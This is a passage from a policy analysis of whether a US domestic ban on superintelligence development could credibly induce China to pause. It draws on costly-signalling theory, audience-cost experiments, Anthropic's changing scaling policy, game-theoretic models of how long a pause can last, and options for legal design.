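In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They reject an American halt on its own because it would gain little time. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, and monitor smaller runs down to 10²². The researchers admit that their plan would give up the American lead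 in AI, and they accept this in return for the agreement. China would make concessions too, since it would have to stop its own development and let others verify that it had.

No state would have to halt alone under this plan. The draft would take effect in stages, starting with openness about each side's AI work and methods of verification and moving to binding limits. A state that later withdrew would have to help neutralize its largest chip clusters over twelve months, so it could not use the coalition's pause to get ahead and then leave.

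The coalition would also put pressure on states that stayed out. The measures MIRI lists are refusing them chips, banning imports of their AI services and imposing sanctions. If a state still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition could sabotage its programme or seize its hardware. States that joined would get access to supervised computing power. For an outsider that doesn't share MIRI's fears, these measures lower the payoff from racing alone, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

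The pressure would be strongest on countries that depend on American or Chinese trade and can't make their own chips. It would be much weaker against China, which is why MIRI treats China as a founding member. So the plan gives no strong reason to expect that an American halt plus sanctions would force a reluctant China to stop. It relies on both governments fearing superintelligence enough to halt together.

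Some first steps would be only a small concession even if China never matched them. Amodei promised independent auditors permanent access to Anthropic's systems and asked his competitors to do the same. The Center for American Progress recommends that both countries publish their research on keeping AI under control, and thinks the United States might gain by publishing even if China did not. Chinese companies could use that research to make their own models safer, and many Americans would use those models.

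## Would a rival believe a domestic AI ban?

An American ban can reassure China only if Chinese leaders expect the United States to keep it. They don't have to be certain, since in the assurance game above, an even chance that the ban would hold was enough for China to pause. In the prisoner's dilemma, China would not pause even if it were certain.

Most research on how states get others to believe them is about threats. After 1945 the United States had to convince others that it would go to war to honor its security commitments around the world. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) describes Schelling's idea of tying one's own hands as an answer to that problem. A domestic AI ban poses the opposite problem, because the United States would have to convince China that it would hold back.

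### Four kinds of costly signal

A state that plans to race in secret can promise to pause as easily as one that means it. Its rival therefore looks for a costly signal, an action burdensome enough that only a sincere state would take it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they don't follow through, for example because voters would punish them (political scientists call this audience costs). They sink costs when they take on an expense at the outset, for example by mobilizing troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

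In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's two kinds of signal differ in when the state bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what it does later. Combining these differences gives four kinds. Quek's example of an installment cost is the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's country. His example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which costs money now but makes a war less damaging if the state carries out its threat to fight. The last column of the table applies his scheme to a promise to pause AI development.

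| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does it depend on keeping the promise? | Example for an AI pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that voters would enforce |
| Sunk | Now | No | Scrapping a cluster of AI chips |
| Installment | Later | No | Years of fees owed to an inspection body under a contract that cannot be cancelled |
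| Reducible | Now | Yes, the state recovers the cost by keeping the promise | A deposit held by a neutral country |

Most real measures combine several kinds of commitment. A presidential pledge ties the president's hands if he makes it publicly and voters care about it, but he can break a private pledge with little consequence.

A criminal statute binds the people it covers, but politicians who repealed it would face only whatever consequences voters imposed.

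Destroying a cluster gives up the value of its chips. It also makes the ban somewhat harder for the government to abandon, because the country would have to replace the chips before it could race at full speed.

A ban would also cost American companies revenue for as long as it lasted, a cost that fits none of the four kinds. Accepting that loss would show that the government is serious, but the loss would also give the government a reason to lift the ban.

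### Why an insincere state might pay more

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies these ideas to powerful AI, meaning systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. Patell and Guest study a US promise not to use such systems to threaten other states' survival. They worry that a rival might start a war to stop the United States from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. Schelling considered a similar danger when he discussed renouncing a surprise-attack weapon.

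In the game in their appendix, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and State B doesn't know which. A sends a signal, and B then decides whether to attack. If B waits, A gains a decisive advantage and can either exploit B or leave it alone. Suppose each side loses 20 in a war, B loses 100 if exploited, and an aggressive A gains 60 by exploiting B, while a restrained A gains nothing.

If A signals by sinking costs, B learns nothing about whether A is restrained or aggressive, because an aggressive A would sink any amount that a restrained A would. A restrained A would sink up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would sink up to 80, because it would also gain 60 later. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

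Tying hands can work because A incurs the penalty only if it exploits B. With a penalty of 60 or more, even an aggressive A has nothing to gain by exploiting B, so B can safely wait without knowing A's intentions. With a penalty of 30, an aggressive A would exploit B and still gain 30, so B would wait only if it thought the chance that A was aggressive was at most 20 percent. As with the forfeit in Schelling's house sale, the penalty must be at least as large as the most A could gain by breaking its word. Reducible costs work under the same condition.

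In this game, a penalty restrains an aggressive state without revealing that it is aggressive. Patell and Guest find an exception when such a state greatly fears losing its lead. It might then prefer an early war to a promise that would stop it from using its advantage, and refusing to promise would reveal its intentions.

They describe two problems, which they call the power shift and the type shift. The first is that the gain from breaking a promise may grow as AI improves, while the penalty does not. A sum of money that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. Such a country might also care less about foreign disapproval. If the gain in the example rose from 60 to 200, a penalty of 60 would no longer deter a country from breaking its promise.

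The second difficulty is that the leaders who made the promise may lose power, or may change their minds once they have more of it. In the appendix's example, B waits only if the chance of a restrained state turning aggressive is no higher than the cost of war divided by the cost of being exploited, which is 20 percent. This formula assumes that aggressive leaders would break the promise despite the penalty. If the penalty were larger than anything they could gain, it would restrain them too, and a change of leaders would not matter.

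### From a pledge about use to a ban on development

Patell and Guest define restraint to exclude refraining from building superintelligence, so their results apply to a ban only where the same reasoning holds.

The reasoning about sunk costs does apply here. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state gets 1 if both race and 4 if both pause, so a sincere state gains 3 by persuading its rival to pause. A state that plans to break its promise and race alone gets 5, so it gains 4. It would therefore accept a larger loss than the sincere state to be believed. If the United States scrapped a cluster, China would learn little about American intentions, though it would know that the United States had fewer chips.

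Growing temptation is probably less of a problem for a ban than for a pledge about use, which has to restrain a state that already has overwhelming power. A successful ban stops the state from acquiring that power. A country that broke a ban early would still need trade and allies, so other states could punish it. The temptation could still grow if better chips or new training methods made restarting development faster.

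How much doubt China could tolerate depends on what it could do instead of trusting the ban. In Patell and Guest's game the alternative is war, which is so bad for B that it accepts some risk of being deceived. China, however, could keep developing AI. If it lost only 5 by doing so and still lost 100 by being deceived, it would tolerate a 5 percent risk.

A statute handles changes of leadership better than a pledge does because it remains in force after the president who signed it leaves office, although a later Congress can repeal it. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials whose records show restraint, and head of the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would be an obvious post for one. They also think regular diplomacy would help, because it would let a rival keep checking whether American aims had changed.

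Patell and Guest count reducible costs among the more promising costly signals they consider. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. If that promise were a domestic AI ban, some of the hardware needed to race would be outside American physical control. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today, and a powerful state might take the chips back by force.

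### What China could observe

Schelling's second requirement was that the other side must see the commitment. China could read an American ban, but it would also need to know whether Americans were obeying it. Bagwell showed that even a small chance of misreading a commitment can remove its value, which is a particular worry here because China could easily misjudge compliance.

China could easily see whether American companies had released new models or were putting up large new buildings, but would find it much harder to see what the chips inside existing buildings were doing. Ten thousand suitable chips could reach the Sanders and Casar bill's training threshold in under twelve days, so a company could fit a forbidden run between permitted jobs. The data centre bill's quarterly reports on energy use and infrastructure would not show whether a company was training a forbidden model or running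 an old one.

According to Patell and Guest, a rival would need to check two claims: that the AI systems it knows about are harmless, and that there are no others. For a ban, the second is harder to check. Ruling out secret data centres might require the United States to let outsiders track large amounts of its computing power. The technology for checking the first claim without revealing trade secrets is at an early stage. Hardware that could limit how AI chips are used may take several more years to develop.

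Classified programmes make a domestic AI ban harder for a rival to believe. The US Department of Defense protects its most sensitive technology in Special Access Programs. The defence secretary can waive normal reporting for some of them, so only a few people on the congressional defence and intelligence committees learn the details. The president can also limit notice of some covert actions to eight senior members of Congress. Most of Congress might therefore not know about a secret AI project, so China could hardly rely on Congress to expose it.

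Patell and Guest propose abolishing the waiver for weapons derived from AI. They warn that this could backfire by making such weapons seem close, which might speed up the race. A domestic ban carries the same risk, because Chinese leaders might take it as a sign that American companies had nearly reached superintelligence.

China also might not distinguish between a company's breach and the government's. Patell and Guest cite research by W. Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power. If an American company broke the ban on its own, Beijing could therefore conclude that the US government had never meant to keep it.

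Visible enforcement would help make a ban believable. American prosecutors bring most charges in public, so China could watch a company lose its licence or an executive go to trial. But an absence of prosecutions could mean that everyone was obeying the law or that nobody was enforcing it. Regular reports by independent auditors would be better evidence.

The definition of superintelligence is another obstacle because there is no agreed test for whether a system meets it. If an administration said that a powerful unreleased model fell short of the definition, China would have no access to the model to check the claim. The limit on training operations is easier to interpret, though it could change every year.

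### A believable ban that China could exploit

NIPP's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China expects Americans to obey AI treaties while China breaks them. It reasons that American courts and officials generally enforce treaties at home, whereas the Communist Party can ensure that the same rules go unenforced in China. It cites Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms agreements as examples of the same pattern.

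Dodge and Hochberg's reasoning about treaties applies at least as well to a domestic ban, which American courts could enforce directly. If they are right, China would have little trouble believing that American companies would obey the ban. Dodge and Hochberg would see this as a reason against it, because they expect China to speed up while the United States slows down. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as it can and deny China the means to do so.

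Their argument is more about what China wants than what it believes. If China would rather pause alongside a country it trusted, the same American reputation for obeying the law would be an advantage.

Dodge and Hochberg offer no direct evidence of what Chinese leaders think about American law, and some of their examples could make Beijing doubt a domestic ban. They describe smugglers and cloud services helping Chinese buyers evade American restrictions on AI chips, and they complain that officials enforce the restrictions poorly. But many of those evasions happened abroad, while a domestic ban would mainly restrict a few large companies on American soil, which officials could monitor more easily.

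They also argue that outsiders can almost never verify compliance with AI rules, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. As an example of how hard it is to verify what people use AI for, they say that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote that part of their article, with their editing. A ban on development would give inspectors more to look for, because large training runs need a great deal of hardware and electricity.

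### Do leaders pay for breaking their word?

If a ban binds the government, it does so mainly because abandoning it would be politically damaging. Researchers have used surveys to try to measure this kind of damage, but nearly always for governments backing down from threats.

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) used survey experiments to test whether people would punish a leader who threatened another country and then backed down. He found that they would, across a wide range of conditions, and that the penalty grew as the crisis escalated. He called this the first direct evidence of audience costs.

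The penalty for backing down may be too small to change what a leader does. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objected that Tomz had not compared this penalty with the political cost of going to war. A president who expects to lose more support by fighting than by backing down will still back down. They ran two large randomized survey experiments on representative samples, measuring approval of the president after every outcome of a crisis, including war. A similar experiment for an AI ban would compare approval of a president who kept the ban while China raced ahead with approval of one who abandoned it. If a president expected voters to blame him more for falling behind than for breaking his promise, their dislike of broken promises would not bind him.

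Quek tested how much a cost adds to a threat's credibility. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults online and told them that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table shows the average ratings.

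| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Small costs added nothing to credibility unless the state could recover them by carrying out the threat. High costs helped in every case except installment costs, where the difference from a costless threat could have been due to chance. Ratings for costless threats ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four scenarios, apparently because the scenarios were worded differently, so comparisons down a column are unreliable.

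If people judge promises in the same way, a ban with light penalties might be no more believable than a statement alone. However, Quek's participants were members of the public judging two imaginary countries. He cites a study in which elites responded to costly signals much as the public did, but that study was not about Chinese officials assessing an American law.

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. They gave four reasons, all of which matter for a domestic AI ban.

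- Leaders rarely lock themselves in. They prefer vague threats, and when they retreat they can say that the other side's action was not the kind they had warned about. A president who wanted to escape a ban could similarly say that a new system was not superintelligence.
- Voters care more about a policy than about whether a leader's actions match his words. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to fight. Voters who had come to dislike a ban would probably not punish a president for ending it.
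- People care about their country's honour and reputation whether or not a leader has made an explicit threat, so the threat itself adds little. Americans who feared losing to China might likewise judge a president on the result of the race, whatever he had promised.
- Authoritarian governments don't understand the threats of democratic leaders in the way the theory requires. China's leaders might not expect American voters to hold a president to a ban.

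The last reason is consistent with Dodge and Hochberg, because Chinese leaders could believe that American companies obey the law but doubt that voters would stop a president from changing it.

Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint made to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. But many voters might defend an AI ban for reasons unrelated to China, such as jobs or safety. Snyder and Borghard's second reason would then help make the ban credible, because voters would be protecting a policy they wanted. The local votes against data centres suggest that a moratorium on building them might have this kind of support.

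Support from both parties would also make a ban more credible. Snyder and Borghard cite Kenneth Schultz's argument that a democratic leader's threats are more credible when the opposition backs them. Chinese leaders would have similar reason to take a ban more seriously if both American parties had voted for it, since an election would then be less likely to end it.

Little of the experimental work concerns promises to hold back. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) studied coercion, in which a state that makes a threat must also assure its target that it will hold back if the target complies. Patell and Guest cite the 2021 study's finding that a reputation for restraint makes such assurances more credible, and a 2025 survey experiment on East Asia in which M. Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. Both results are encouraging for a ban, but neither study concerns a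 state that bans a technology at home while its rival remains free to develop it. If reputation matters as much as Cebul and colleagues found, China's belief in an American ban would also depend on how the United States had kept its earlier promises.

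## How does the ability to undo a ban affect its bargaining value?

China would find an American ban easier to believe if Congress could not easily repeal it. But the United States then could not easily threaten to resume, so China could race without worrying that American companies would soon start again.

In the assurance game the promise is enough, as shown earlier, but in the prisoner's dilemma China also has to expect the United States to resume if China races. The ideal ban would therefore be hard to lift for any reason except Chinese racing.

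How quickly the United States could resume development after a ban depends on how easily the government can lift it (legal reversibility) and how quickly developers can then restart (practical reversibility). A president could cancel an executive order in a day, but if companies had scrapped their chips, they could not resume development for years. If a statute imposed the ban but left the chips running, engineers might be ready to restart long before Congress repealed it.

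### Who can lift it

A legislature can repeal a ban, or it can write a way out into the law from the start. This can be a trigger clause, a waiver that lets the president or another official set the ban aside, or a sunset that ends the ban on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it.

A company's pledge is much easier to undo than any of these. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to make its safeguards stricter as its models became more capable, and to pause if it could not put them in place in time. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and one other officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. Nobody outside the company has to agree. By 8 July Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy.

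Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member defended the change by writing that the company preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he cannot steer towards the Sirens, whereas Anthropic's board had only ever made commitments it could undo.

The pledge also had a loophole. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, describes a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Many people still thought the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic did not correct them. Some of those people have lost trust in the company. Williams and Freund nevertheless think it was better for Anthropic to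 drop the pledge openly than to keep one it would not have honoured.

A statute is slower to undo than a company policy, because repeal takes a new act of Congress. Legislators have to vote in public, and the statute stays in force while they argue. A national ban would also bind every American developer at once, which removes part of Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment. Anthropic said that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Under a national ban, American competitors could not go ahead, but Chinese ones could, and members of Congress who wanted repeal could then make almost the same argument.

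Anthropic's experience also supports the earlier worry that an administration could escape a ban by declining to call a system superintelligent. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration would have required costly safeguards or a pause.

### Getting started again

Even after a ban is repealed, companies need chips, people and models to resume development. A training ban would leave the chips in place, and companies could use them to serve customers until training resumed. A ban on new data centres would weaken the threat to resume development for longer, because buildings and power supplies take a long time to build and a rival would have kept adding them in the meantime.

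Researchers might leave for other fields or other countries. Companies could retain some of them and keep their skills current by moving them to safety research. Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, cost almost nothing to store. If the ban required companies to delete the weights, companies would have to repeat the training.

Companies would keep some of their knowledge under any ban, since researchers cannot unlearn their methods. But preparation cannot make up for the progress a rival makes while the other side is stopped.

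Keeping chips ready and teams together makes the threat to resume more believable, but it also lets a government that never meant to keep its promise break it sooner. China could not tell from the chips alone whether the government meant to keep its promise.

### How slow can the response be?

A simple calculation shows how much delay the threat can tolerate. Suppose a rival gains *g* for each month it races alone, and the paused state resumes after *d* months. Both then race, which costs the rival *L* compared with a mutual pause. Cheating brings the rival *g* × *d* and costs it *L*, so the threat deters cheating only if:

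*g* × *d* < *L*

If *g* is 1 and *L* is 6, the paused state must resume racing in less than six months, because at six months the rival's gain equals its loss.

The delay includes every step between the first violation and the first new training run. Suppose the United States takes two months to notice Chinese racing, Congress takes three to repeal the ban, and companies take two to restart. The delay is then seven months, and China gains 1 by cheating. If a trigger clause lifted the ban as soon as officials confirmed the violation, the delay would fall to four months and China would lose 2 by cheating.

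Deterrence depends on how long China expects the delay to be. If Congress could act in a month but Chinese leaders expected it to take a year, they would cheat, and the United States would have to carry out a threat meant to prevent cheating.

The value of *L* depends on how the rival sees the danger. If a government fears a mutual race, *L* is large and even a slow response can deter it. If a government prefers a mutual race to a mutual pause, as Trump seems to, *L* is negative and no response is fast enough to deter it.

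The calculation also assumes that the paused state always notices cheating. Suppose the pause is due to last 36 months and the United States would resume three months after the cheating began, if it noticed. The rival would end up three months behind if caught and gain 36 months if never caught. Cheating would then benefit the rival on average unless the chance of noticing is above about 92 percent.

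The inequality's most serious omission is that a lead can become decisive. The inequality gives each month that China races alone the same value, so a large enough *L* can always make up for a slow response. But if four months alone were enough for China to gain a lasting military advantage, a response in month five would come too late, however much China disliked a mutual race. The United States would have to resume before China gained that advantage, as well as satisfy the inequality.

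### How long does a paused leader stay ahead?

In the inequality, a month of racing alone is always worth the same. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), models how a follower's progress changes after the leader stops. The calibration is illustrative, with some numbers chosen by Gan and others taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

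The follower in Gan's model advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is what it learns from the leader's work. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. Suppose the follower starts six months behind and initially covers 4.9 units of progress a month, 1 from its own research and 3.9 from diffusion. The gap is then 6 × 4.9, or 29.4 units. If the leader halts, the follower's pace falls to about 3 units a month by the time the gap has halved and to 1 a month at the end, so it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

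When Gan's calibration includes growing computing power, it still gives 12 months, and diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. This supports Casar's claim that an American pause would slow China down too. But the effect is temporary, and the American lead is gone after 12 months.

Gan considers the period from when AI can automate software engineering to when it surpasses top human experts in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. A leader that went through this period at full speed, using 5 percent of its computing power for safety research, would have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The table shows the chance that either country causes one while the follower races.

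| What the leader does | Risk if the first country to finish ends the danger for both | Risk if each country must finish separately |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves its research computing power to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and uses all its computing power to serve customers | 71% | 96% |
| Slows down whenever the monthly risk would exceed a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
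| Uses only older models to do AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of computing power and gives 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |

Two of the domestic rules make the world more dangerous than a race does, at least under the first assumption. The risk ceiling lowers the chance that the leader's own programme causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the rule on older models lowers it to 68 percent. But both rules slow the leader down late in the period, when its systems are most powerful. The follower then catches up, and because its safety work is weaker, it adds more danger than the leader removes.

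AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* prefers a risk ceiling because it delays the slowdown, which is also why Gan finds it harmful. Slowing down late gives people more time when the danger is greatest and AI systems are most useful for safety research. The two disagree partly because Gan keeps the ceiling fixed, whereas the AI Futures Project would relax it if China accelerated.

The results for a pause also depend heavily on how companies use their chips. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal is a temporary pause during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. It would be easy to enforce, but in Gan's calibration it removes much less risk than a pause that pays for safety research.

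A 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27 percent risk, hardly better than the 29 percent from a pause by the leader alone. But the leader cannot extend its pause without letting the follower overtake it, while two countries that pause together can continue, which lowers the risk to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36. These low figures hold only if the first country through the dangerous period then protects everyone. If the follower still has to get through it on its own, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79 percent risk.

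### Why time to respond runs out

A mutual pause keeps the visible gap between the two countries fixed, but it does not stop them from buying chips. A follower that starts cheating later has more computing power, so it catches up faster. The response window, the time a state has to restart or otherwise respond to a rival's advance, therefore shrinks during the pause. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up, while one that cheats after two years needs 5.74 months.

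Gan then asks when two governments would agree to pause and pay for inspections. Each gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 0.6 if it waits while the other races. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both get 1. Neither country gains by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent, because cheating that succeeds 68 percent of the time yields about 2.5 on average, no more than complying does.

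As the window shrinks, inspectors must find a secret programme faster to keep that 32 percent chance. Faster inspections cost more, and neither government will pay more than it gains from cooperating. In the base case, both will pay for inspections that take an average of 18 months to find a secret programme, but not for faster ones. The third column below converts Gan's monthly detection rates into average detection times.

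| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Average time to find a secret programme that would just deter cheating | Each country's payoff after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

Cooperation can last until month 18.9, but Gan's result doesn't guarantee it, because both countries will still race if each expects the other to. By month 24, each country would do better to race, for a payoff of 1, than to pay for adequate inspections.

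In this model, cooperation lasts until month 18.9 if the leader restarts as soon as inspectors find a violation. If restarting takes one month, cooperation lasts only until month 14.8, and if it takes two, until month 10.9. Each month of delay therefore shortens the agreement by about four months. The base case requires a response window of at least 6.89 months, and the follower's catch-up time is at most 12 months, so a delay of more than about five months would rule out an agreement from the first day. If Congress took half a year to repeal a ban, that delay alone would rule out an agreement.

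The date also depends on other assumptions. If inspections cost half as much, cooperation would remain possible until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it would never be possible. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If both countries committed to matching each other's safety research, cooperation would last until month 25.5 because it would be worth more.

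The window shortens because computing power grows, so a pause that also stopped both countries from adding chips would keep it from shortening further. A moratorium on data centres in only one country would not, because the rival's computing power is what shortens the window.

### How far to trust the month

Gan calls 18.9 months a conditional boundary for his inputs, not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. Of those inputs, the payoffs matter most. A government that cheats successfully gets 3.2, compared with 2.5 for cooperating, which is a small gain when the prize might include military dominance. If cheating successfully were worth 4, with the other payoffs unchanged, his formulas would rule out cooperation from the start. The small gain from cheating is also why a one-in-three chance of being caught is enough to deter Gan's governments, while the simpler calculation above required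 92 percent.

Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In his calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the halted leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster once it restarts after the 36-month pause. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating and the clock would matter less.

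In his base case, Gan assumes the follower has only as much research strength as about 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would provide. On the figures given earlier, China has roughly a fifth as much AI computing capacity as the United States. In Gan's closest case to that, the follower's research is worth about 18 percent of the leader's computing power, and cooperation ends at month 2.5. This comparison may overstate China's research strength, since Chinese companies may use their chips less efficiently or spread them over more projects. But the base case probably overestimates how long China would need.

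The six-month lag is also uncertain. Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind American ones. Stanford University's AI Index, as quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero Stanford report shows* (2026), found that the performance gap had effectively closed. Gan finds that cooperation between two countries with equal capability and computing power would last until month 12.4 if a cheat needed a 12-month lead to win, but would never start if a six-month lead were enough.

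A government also has to be willing to restart. With Gan's chosen payoffs it is, because racing gives it 1 and waiting gives it 0.6. But those payoffs assume that a mutual race ends in catastrophe only 40 percent of the time. When Gan uses the scenario's own 80 percent, the leader would rather wait than race. Like Schelling's man on the porch, it then can't make a believable threat, and no inspections can deter the follower. The threat becomes believable only 6.1 months into the pause, once safety research has made a race less deadly, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4.

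Gan acknowledges that he does not model governments renewing the agreement repeatedly, which could help them cooperate, or inspectors raising false alarms, which could make cooperation harder. He also assumes that spending on chips continues during a pause, although companies with less use for them might buy fewer. His results are better evidence for the direction of each effect than for specific dates. Delay in restarting, cheap computing power and a close rival all shorten the time that a promise to resume can sustain a pause. The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the plan Gan set out to test, would need either much better inspections than his base case assumes or a limit on new chips.

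### Five ways to write the law

The designs below differ in how much they reassure a rival and in how quickly they let the United States respond.

| Design | How it ends | Promise to a rival that pauses | Threat to a rival that races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Repeal | Strong | Weak, because Congress must act first |
| Sunset | A fixed date, unless Congress renews it | Strong until the date, then uncertain | Stronger as the date approaches |
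| Trigger clause | A stated event, such as a rival's violation | Strong if the event is hard to fake | Strong if the evidence arrives in time |
| Reciprocity clause | For each country, comparable rules | Offers chips or market access, not restraint | Withholds them, but does not bring back racing |
| Fixed rule of response | Restrictions rise and fall with the rival's conduct | Strong, and renewed each time the rival complies | Strong, and in proportion to the violation |

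A permanent ban, like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, suits a rival that would pause if it felt safe. It is the weakest design against a rival that would cheat, because the United States would have to pass a new law before responding. Repeal would be slowest if Americans disagreed about whether China had cheated, as they probably would if the evidence were secret. Supporters could pass a rule in advance that guaranteed a quick vote on repeal, but this would weaken the promise.

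A sunset can limit the damage from cheating even if nobody detects it. Until shortly before month 24 in Gan's calibration, the follower needs more than six months to catch up. If an American pause lapsed every six months unless Congress renewed it, a follower that started cheating at the beginning of a period would still be behind when the period ended. This protection disappears if Congress renews the pause without noticing the cheating, because the follower then gets another six months. A short sunset also has a drawback for a rival that complies, since the pause might lapse because of a dispute in Congress unrelated to China.

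A trigger clause comes closest to making a ban hard to lift for every reason except one. It also shortens the legal delay, and in Gan's base case each month saved is worth about four months of cooperation. The 1992 US law on nuclear tests had such a clause. For AI, someone has to decide whether the triggering event has happened. If the president decides alone, a president who wanted to end the ban could announce a violation on thin evidence, so China would trust the clause no more than a waiver. Having an independent body decide would make the promise stronger but might slow the response.

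Whether a conditional ban is in force from the start matters as much as what triggers a change. Congress could ban development now and suspend the ban if China raced, or pass a ban that took effect only once China adopted one. When evidence about China is unclear, the United States stays paused under the first version and keeps racing under the second. Anthropic made a similar switch, from the first approach to the second, in 2026. Williams and Freund explain that its old policy started with strict safeguards and let the company relax them if competitors did not match them, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards and adds stricter ones if competitors do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead. A ban that starts only after China's gives away nothing but offers China no reassurance, and both countries could wait indefinitely.

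Under a trigger, lifting the ban lets companies decide whether to race. They compete for customers, so they would probably resume the banned work even if officials were afraid. A frightened government could therefore make its threat more believable by giving up the choice, like Schelling's motorist, who leaves the decision to sue to his insurer. But a false alarm could start a race that neither government wanted and that companies would have reason to prolong.

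Reciprocity clauses, such as the one on chip exports in the data centre bill, change what a rival gets from trade without changing American restraint. A state that fears superintelligence can carry out a threat to withhold chips without hesitation, since doing so doesn't require it to build anything dangerous. But a clause based on a rival's laws won't detect a secret programme that breaks them, and it cannot stop a rival that makes its own chips.

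Under a fixed rule of response, the United States decides in advance what it will do for each action China might take, including returning to a pause after a violation. The AI Futures Project suggests something like this for its risk ceiling. The United States would first set the ceiling at a level it could meet alone while staying ahead. It would then respond in kind if China adopted similar regulation and relax the limit if China accelerated. Because the response comes in steps, a mistaken accusation would harm both sides less than the end of a ban would, and the two countries could return to a pause without passing new laws.

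Such a rule is weaker the more it relies on the judgment of the side applying it. Anthropic's new policy includes a rule of this kind. If the company has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to know whether such a condition applies and will have to use its best judgment. A rival government could not check that judgment, so a rule for lifting the ban would have to name observable events, as Schelling advised for threats. It would also have to fix the number of days before the United States lifted the ban, and that number would have to fall over time if both countries kept adding chips. In Gan's calibration, a leader that detects cheating ten months after it began can still recover if the follower started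 on the first day of the pause, but not if the follower started a year in.

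## What happened when states restrained themselves before a treaty?

Governments have several times given up a weapon or a product before any treaty obliged them to. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), written for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, compares three such episodes: the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet halt to nuclear tests in 1985 and the nuclear withdrawals of 1991. In 1991 the Soviet Union matched the American withdrawals within eight days. After the 1969 renunciation, however, it signed a treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built them.

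### Biological weapons, 1969

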